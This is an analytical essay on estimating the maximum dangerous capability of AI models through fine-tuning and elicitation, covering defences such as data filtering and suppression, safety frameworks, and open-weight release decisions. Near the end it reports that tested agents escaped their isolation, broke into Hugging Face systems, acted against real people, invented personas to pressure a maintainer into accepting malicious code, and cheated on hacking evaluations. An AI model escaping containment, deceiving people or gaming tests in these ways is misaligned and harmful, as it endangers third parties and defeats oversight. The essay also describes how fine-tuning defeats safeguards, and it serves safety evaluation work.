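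Hossain and colleagues also show that a defence can succeed against one attack budget and fail against another. They tuned a defence called Booster against a weakened attack of at most 64 steps, in which 2% of the training data was harmful. On Qwen3-8B, the tuned defence reduced harmfulness after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness still reached at least 0.82 in every version they tested. Someone who saw only the weakened test might think the defence had lowered the maximum harmfulness the model could reach.

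### Filtering the pre-training data

Filtering dangerous material out of training data has a better record than adding defences after training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on unfiltered data and some on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. Their strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of documents, with no visible loss of unrelated abilities. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on the kind of material the filters removed, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning more than ten times as long as models with the best defences added after training.

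The experiment does not show where recovery would have stopped. The researchers set the training length in advance, at two passes through the available data, instead of continuing until the score levelled off. They write that an adversary who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run more, that a few thousand extra steps would cost very little, and that their attacks give only a lower bound on the worst case. O'Brien and colleagues present the 10,000-step endpoint as an amount of training that the models resisted, while *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the most training that recovery took.

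Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one such run costs about $50 if the adversary already has the data. Collecting the data could cost far more. O'Brien and colleagues used a dataset and tests that had cost over $200,000 to make, and they suggest that an adversary might need to spend tens of thousands of dollars on data and expert help. That expense would stop the novice with $1,000 but not the small criminal group in the earlier table. If anyone published a suitable dataset, the novice would need only about $50 and someone able to run the training.

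The protein study is closer to a saturation test because it measures recovery against a known target. Protein language models learn patterns in the amino acid sequences of proteins. Maiwald and colleagues trained such models at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. They then fine-tuned filtered models on the withheld viral proteins until the models matched the performance of unfiltered models of the same size.

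Performance recovered almost completely. The most expensive recovery, on the largest model, took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip, or $47 to $79. Recovery was harder for larger models. For one large group of viral proteins, a model 20 times as large needed between 32 and 83 times as much compute. If another twentyfold increase had the same effect, recovery would cost roughly $1,500 to $6,600 for a model with 60 billion parameters. Nobody has tested this extrapolation, and the study used only one model design and one training run per model.

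The effect of filtering on the model's maximum performance depended on what data the adversary had. In one experiment, Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned the largest filtered model to predict the effects of mutations, using only non-viral proteins. Its score on viral proteins, measured as a correlation with laboratory results, rose from 0.141 to 0.214. An unfiltered model with the same fine-tuning stayed ahead throughout and finished 0.091 higher. Filtering therefore seems to have lowered the maximum for an adversary without viral data, at least over that length of training. However, most of the relevant protein data is public, and filtering added less than $80 to the costs of an adversary who had viral data.

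If a model's training data was filtered, evaluators should therefore fine-tune the model on the missing material, or a safe substitute, before treating a low score as the best the model can do. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss on biology data after filtering its training data, though OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that further pre-training on the removed documents might add knowledge.

### A twentyfold delay

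A newer defence makes filtered models much slower to retrain. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the pre-training data as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. At regular intervals during pre-training, they also trained the model to get worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then measured how much medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered one. The table gives the results in millions of tokens.

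| Model size (parameters) | Filtering whole documents | Filtering individual tokens | Filtering, then unlearning after training | Filtering plus suppression during pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

Unlearning, which trains a finished model to lose particular knowledge, added little. With suppression during pre-training, the largest model took 20 times as long to retrain as it did with filtering alone, compared with 3 times as long for the smallest. This advantage may keep growing in larger models, although Glarou and Jaggi trained each model only once and used a weaker setting for the largest.

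Every model still reached the unfiltered level, so by this measure the defence only delays adaptation. In a longer attack, about eight times the length needed to reach that level, the suppressed model remained worse at separate medical questions than the model with document filtering alone. This is only weak evidence that the defence also lowers the performance a model can eventually reach, because the suppressed model ended no worse than the model with token filtering and the attack was again of fixed length.

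The delay is also small in absolute terms. Training a model of this size on 2.09 million tokens takes roughly 1.3 × 10<sup>16</sup> arithmetic operations, which one H100 can do in less than a minute for about five cents. The same factor of 20 would matter a great deal if it raised a cost from $10,000 to $200,000. Researchers should therefore report how much money and data recovery takes, as well as how many times better a defence is than a baseline.

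The delay from a safeguard also shrinks as adaptation gets cheaper. If the price halves every year, a safeguard that makes adaptation twenty times as expensive is offset in a little over four years. Only one group has to pay that price before publishing its adapted model for everyone else. Lowering the most dangerous performance the model can reach would limit how dangerous that published version could be. Casper and colleagues doubt that safeguards in the weights can achieve this. They write that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so practical defences can only make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently onerous.

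To tell whether a safeguard only delays adaptation or also lowers the performance a model can reach, evaluators should give the same training to the defended model and an undefended version of it. If the defended model catches up, the safeguard only delayed adaptation. If both models stop improving and the defended one still performs worse, that is some evidence that the safeguard lowers the ceiling for that training method and data.

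### Predicting attacks that nobody has tried

Changing a model's weights may also reveal how it would respond to prompts evaluators have not thought of. This would be useful for closed models, which their developers can fine-tune but most users cannot. A talk on this research, *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks*, distinguishes attacks that change the weights from attacks that change the model's hidden activations, the internal signals it computes while processing and generating text.

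Che et al. (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, found that the success of tampering attacks predicted the success of held-out prompt-based attacks. The predictions were conservative, in that tampering tended to bring out at least as much harmful capability as the held-out prompts. Models' resistance to different attacks also varied along only a few dimensions, which helps explain why results from one kind of attack help predict results from another. The best unlearning methods failed within 16 steps of fine-tuning.

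This is an observed pattern, so a new kind of prompt could break it. Filtering may be an exception. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but they could answer questions about biological threats when the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer. An evaluator who had only fine-tuned these models would have underestimated what they could do with such a document in the prompt.

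It is unclear how much this matters. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document may not need the model's help to use it. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that experts are better than novices at searching for and using technical information, and that the same may be true of models, though they know of no direct test of this on large models.

A defence called Circuit Breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, stopped the filtered models from using the supplied abstracts. It failed when O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models, as did all their other defences. A saturation test of a filtered model should therefore include runs in which the fine-tuned model can also search for and read documents.

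## Using the estimate in release decisions

A saturation test gives a developer a best observed score, an estimated ceiling and a margin of error. To decide whether to release the model, the developer compares these with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous capability at which a company's policy or a regulator requires stronger safeguards. The reliability of this comparison depends on how well evaluators elicited the model's capabilities, so most safety policies also specify how hard evaluators must try.

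### What current rules require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Under the April 2025 version, tests should approximate what the adversary in the threat model could get the model to do. Evaluators use a copy of the model that almost never refuses, with the best scaffolds available, and fine-tune it if OpenAI plans to publish the weights. The framework treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound, as the blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out. The post also notes that the framework gives no details of the capability tests, so the framework does not settle how much fine-tuning is enough. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

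Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 assumes a realistic attacker who may have stolen the weights. Evaluators therefore test models without safety training and give them at least basic fine-tuning so that they follow instructions, use tools and seldom refuse. They also informally forecast how much the results could rise with better elicitation before the next full test. The company's first policy, from 2023, set a numerical margin. Its tests had to give warning while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level in effective compute, which combines training compute with gains in efficiency.

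Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 uses early-warning tests with an alert level set below the dangerous level. Evaluators give the model scaffolding and "other augmentations", which may or may not include fine-tuning. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both since revised their frameworks.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires evaluators to minimise under-elicitation and to match what realistic misusers could do, with techniques such as fine-tuning and extra test-time compute. Companies must also leave a safety margin for under-elicitation and for improvements after the test. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers the code's four kinds of risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and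 loss of control.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include the largest developers. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes members' practice and is not binding. It lists proper elicitation as a condition of valid findings and discusses when a score close to a threshold calls for deeper testing.

| | Adversary | Fine-tuning | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | The one in the threat model | If the weights will be public | Result counts as a lower bound |
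| Anthropic, October 2024 | Realistic attacker, possibly with stolen weights | Basic fine-tuning at least | Informal forecast |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Varies with the danger level | Not named | Alert level below the dangerous one |
| EU code, July 2025 | Realistic misusers | Named as a technique | Required, without a figure |
| Frontier Model Forum, April 2025 | Left to each developer | Left to each developer | Left to each developer |

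None of these texts requires a developer to show that performance has levelled off. The EU code comes closest, because a curve that is still rising is clear evidence of under-elicitation. None of the versions in the table gives the margin as a number of points or a multiple of the adversary's budget either. Two companies could therefore test identical models, stop at very different places on the curve, and both comply.

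### When the estimate straddles the threshold

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights and has set its danger line at 50% on 300 hacking tasks. After $64,000 of fine-tuning, the best version scores 42%, and the last doubling of the budget added 3 points. With six attempts at each task, the margin of error is 3.3 points, so the best observed score is below the line even with the margin added.

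The ceiling is less certain. It depends on how fast the gains are shrinking, which is described by the steepness, B, of the S-shaped curve that Khatri and colleagues used. For example, the evaluators' data might fit any value of B between 0.5 and 1.5.

| Steepness B | Gain still to come | Estimated ceiling | Ceiling plus margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.6 points | 43.6% | 46.9% |
| 1 | 3.0 points | 45.0% | 48.3% |
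| 0.5 | 7.2 points | 49.2% | 52.5% |

Only the bottom row ends above the line, but the evaluators cannot rule out that case. If B is 0.5 and the model's true score is 3.3 points higher than the measured one, its score passes 50% after three more doublings, at a budget of $512,000. In this pessimistic case, the model would be dangerous in the hands of a criminal group with $1 million but not a novice with $1,000.

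The developer could test further by doubling the budget twice more, to $256,000. This would add about 2.3 points if B is 1, or 3.6 if B is 0.5. The standard error of a measured gain on this test is 1.4 points, as large as the difference between the two cases, so a longer training run would do little by itself to show which value of B is right. Using 600 tasks with 13 attempts at each would cut the error to about 0.7 points, so it makes sense to improve the test before paying for the longer run.

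Safeguards are another option, though most safeguards for open weights only delay misuse. A safeguard that made adaptation twenty times as expensive would move the pessimistic crossing point from $512,000 to about $10 million, which is beyond the criminal group's budget for now. The developer of a closed model could also monitor use and refuse fine-tuning jobs that involve hacking.

Delaying the release of a model's weights is useful if evaluators test the model in the meantime. A developer can do this by offering the model through its API first. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, took this approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro, announcing the model on 24 October 2026 and promising the weights by 4 November (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Eleven days is too short for a proper saturation test, but releasing the weights after the API is the right order.

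A developer that releases the weights immediately is betting that one of the upper rows of the table is correct. If the developer gives the pessimistic case a 10% chance, releasing now does more harm than good on average whenever the harm in that case would be more than ten times the benefit. It is hard to see how a few months' head start could justify that risk for harms on the scale that OpenAI's framework describes. I expect a careful developer of open-weight models to act on the upper end of the estimate and withhold the weights until a better test has lowered it.

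OpenAI faced a similar choice with a closed model. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached Critical, the framework's highest level. After gathering more evidence and running more tests, OpenAI had concluded by 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, that the model did meet the threshold because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. This conclusion required stronger safeguards before release. Constantin puts the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of compute.

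A developer can also act on the upper estimate without waiting for proof. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes treating three models as High in cybersecurity and biology and releasing them with matching safeguards. This works well for closed models, where a false alarm means some extra monitoring, but there is no equivalent intermediate option for open weights.

### Why the estimate expires

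The result of a saturation test holds for the methods and prices at the time of testing. In 2024, METR tried to measure how quickly methods improve, using 195 fairly easy tasks for AI agents. With the same simple scaffold, GPT-4 solved 5% of the tasks straight after pre-training, and the version that OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30%. METR then added better prompts, more tools and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions at each step. The score rose to 38%, a gain too small to be statistically significant.

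METR tentatively concluded that it is not easy to make a model much more capable once its developer has trained it competently for such work. This is somewhat reassuring for a developer worried that its estimate will expire. But METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, and it expected that substantial room for improvement remained. Its agents had also stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task, whereas the newer models that AISI tested in 2026 were still improving at 50 million. An evaluator who applied METR's token limit to those models would have missed most of what they could do.

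Prices are easier to track. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If reaching the danger line costs C today, an adversary has a budget of b, and prices fall by a factor of r each year, the estimate is safe against that adversary for

t = ln(C / b) / ln(r) years.

With C at the $512,000 of the pessimistic case, this gives:

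| Adversary's budget | Prices halve every year | Prices fall 13-fold every year |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 9 years | 2.4 years |
| $50,000 | 3.4 years | 11 months |
| $1 million | Already affordable | Already affordable |

The right-hand column is probably too pessimistic for one fixed model. Much of the price drop that Epoch AI measured comes from new models that reach an old score more cheaply, and the price of fine-tuning last year's model may not fall as fast. But the danger to the public is the same whichever model becomes cheap. If prices fall at the faster rate, a safeguard that raises the cost of adaptation twentyfold keeps it above today's unprotected cost for about 14 months.

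A closed-model developer can use the same arithmetic to set its safety margin. A 13-fold fall is 3.7 doublings a year, so someone with a fixed budget moves almost two doublings along the curve in six months. If each doubling still adds 3 points, the score could rise by up to 5.5 points between half-yearly tests. Adding 3.3 points for measurement error brings the margin to 8.8 points, so a model that scores 42% would be too close to a line of 50%.

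Developers can tie retesting to events as well as dates. Anthropic's 2024 policy calls for a new full assessment once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation have accumulated.

If retesting an open model gives a bad result, it is too late to change the release. Retesting is still worthwhile, because defenders learn what attackers can now do and developers of later models learn what their own models might be able to do after adaptation. But an open-model developer has to set a margin that covers the model's whole useful life, while a closed-model developer can renew its margin every six months.

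### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In December 2026, AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AISI ran Kimi as released, through Moonshot's API, without first fine-tuning or jailbreaking it, and that Kimi refused nothing. Mythos 5 ran with its safeguards switched off. Both models had the same scaffold, a standard set of hacking tools and no internet access, and Kimi had up to 200 million tokens per attempt. The test therefore included a good deal of adaptation through tools and test-time compute, but no changes to the weights.

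| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life: starts inside a small company network with baseline security | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Doing Life Advanced: starts outside, with no login | 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Zero Energy: has no known way in | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

With samples this small, "comparable" is a loose description. Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate from 7% to 65%. The exact rate hardly matters for an attacker with many targets, because at 30%, ten attempts on similar networks would almost certainly produce at least one success. Each successful run cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, each success would cost about $140 on average, which a novice can afford.

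*UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest range. Kimi's score of zero therefore reflects a limit of the model as tested, and nobody has shown whether fine-tuning would raise that score.

That experiment is particularly worth running because, as Maier describes, Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before it published the weights. The Next Web reported in October that this lowered the score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Someone with the weights could try to train the skill back in, so AISI's result is a lower bound on what Kimi could do after further training.

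Kimi's history also shows how quickly a reassuring result can become outdated. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart tested the previous open-weight model, Kimi K3. NIST, the agency that houses the American institute, reports that K3 never took full control of a target in 41 attempts at writing exploits, while the most cyber-capable models averaged 20 successes in 41. On the hacking test that The Next Web mentions, K3 had scored 33%. Maier writes that K3.1 Pro has the same base and differs mainly in its further training, which included substantially more RL. Within about three months, then, Moonshot had adapted K3 into a far more dangerous model and published the result. The July score was therefore far below what K3 could reach after adaptation. But Moonshot had a developer's compute and skill, so the case is only weak evidence of what a criminal group could have done with K3.

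### Absolute and marginal risk

A model's absolute risk is the danger it poses in itself, and its marginal risk is the danger its release adds beyond that of the models and tools people already have. OpenAI considered both before it released gpt-oss. The argument for considering marginal risk is that if people can already download an equally dangerous model for free, withholding another one protects nobody and loses the benefits of release. AISI says these benefits include private hosting, tailoring to specific tasks and safety research.

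But each release changes the baseline for the next developer. Suppose the best open model scores 30% after full adaptation, the danger line is at 50%, and each developer may release any model that adds no more than 3 points. After seven releases that each add 3 points, the best open model scores 51%. The seventh release crosses the line, even though it adds no more than each of the six before it and all seven developers followed the rule.

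Relative assessments, which the Frontier Model Forum lists among common practices, can drift in a similar way. A developer compares its new model with one already judged safe enough and needs no further proof if the new model scores lower. If "about the same" also counts as a pass, small errors add up from one model to the next. Comparing scores at release is also risky because the model that scores lower then may reach a higher score after adaptation.

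Companies may also loosen their rules in response to each other. *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections, but said it would still keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Even so, the least careful developer would have some influence over every other developer's standards.

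Now that Kimi K3.1 Pro is openly available, any developer can argue that releasing another open model of the same strength adds no risk. The argument may be right for that one release. It would have been wrong for Kimi itself, even though Mythos 5 was already on the market and about as capable, because Anthropic can monitor Mythos 5 and withdraw it, and AISI saw its full ability only because it could switch the safeguards off. The baseline for an open release should therefore not include closed models at the level they reach without safeguards.

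A fair comparison also has to adapt both models in the same way and include cost. A model that only matches Kimi's score still adds quite a lot of risk if it runs on a laptop. To stop the baseline from drifting, a regulator or an industry body could freeze it at a stated date, or apply a marginal test only to models below an absolute limit. I think the absolute limit has to come first, because showing that one more release changes little doesn't show that the total risk is acceptable.

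AISI's tracking roughly shows how fast the baseline moves. In July it estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Kimi arrived about four and a half months after Mythos 5. Faisal reports that AISI expects open-weight models to match today's closed frontier during 2027. Defenders can use that interval, which is one of the better arguments for delaying a release even when a rival is likely to catch up.

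### Objections to judging by the saturated level

Real adversaries often won't get as far as a professional team with a large budget. METR's small gain on GPT-4 supports this, and overestimating the danger deprives the public of a useful model. Evaluators can therefore state the cost of reaching the danger line and compare it with a named adversary's resources, as in the example above. They can reserve the ceiling for open releases, where adversaries act after the release and have years to adapt the model.

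Critics also doubt that we can infer much about harm from test scores. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, from June 2026, reports sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Claude Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, yet its launch led to no catastrophe. But a few weeks without a catastrophe is only weak evidence of safety. If a model raised the chance of a catastrophe to 10% a year, the chance of getting through two months without one would still be about 98%.

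The doubt about the tests themselves is harder to answer. AISI's new ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and two of the three contain planted routes for the attacker. AISI also found in July that models cheated in all of its hacking evaluations, which can inflate a score. More adaptation does not fix these problems, and may raise a model's test score without making it more capable of a real attack. The Frontier Model Forum describes threat simulations that come closer to real harm, such as having novices carry out a stand-in for the core steps of an attack, with and without the model. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that developers should state the assumptions that connect their proxy tasks to the danger, so that others can challenge them. If the connection is weak, the estimated ceiling is a poor basis for a release decision, because it could understate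 or overstate the danger.

A saturation test is also expensive, because it takes many training runs and each point on the curve may need thousands of attempts. OpenAI's framework separates cheap, frequent tests from rarer "Deep Dives", and a saturation test belongs with the deep dives. A developer can skip it when a model is far below the threshold after moderate fine-tuning, or when it already intends to apply the safeguards for the higher level. The $256,000 in the example above is under 3% of what gpt-oss-120b's training run would have cost at the rental price used earlier. Time is often scarcer than money, and a company that leaves two weeks between the end of training and the launch won't have time to do the test.

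The objection to such testing that gained the most force in 2026 is that it creates the danger it is supposed to measure. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking evaluation in July in which agents had open internet access and the developers' misuse filters were off, so that AISI could measure the agents' maximum capability. In 10 of 122 runs, agents acted against real people and organisations, 19 times in total. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found that no harm resulted, but wrote that it was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

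OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes another case, in which models in an internal test with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to isolate them and, without being told to, broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Both cases are arguments for better containment. AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests and, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains, resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after it had restricted internet access, introduced live monitoring and revised how it designs evaluations. AISI states that the environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. Restricting internet access may make the estimate too low, because a real attacker would have that access. Evaluators can recover part of the difference by giving the agent a local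 copy of the documents and tools it would have looked up.

Fine-tuning also creates a security risk because it produces a set of weights trained to be as harmful as possible. If the original model will be public anyway, stealing this copy only saves a thief the work of fine-tuning, but if the original is closed, the copy may be the most dangerous file the company owns. Evaluators should store it at least as securely as the original and delete it once they have the scores and any reviewer has finished with it.
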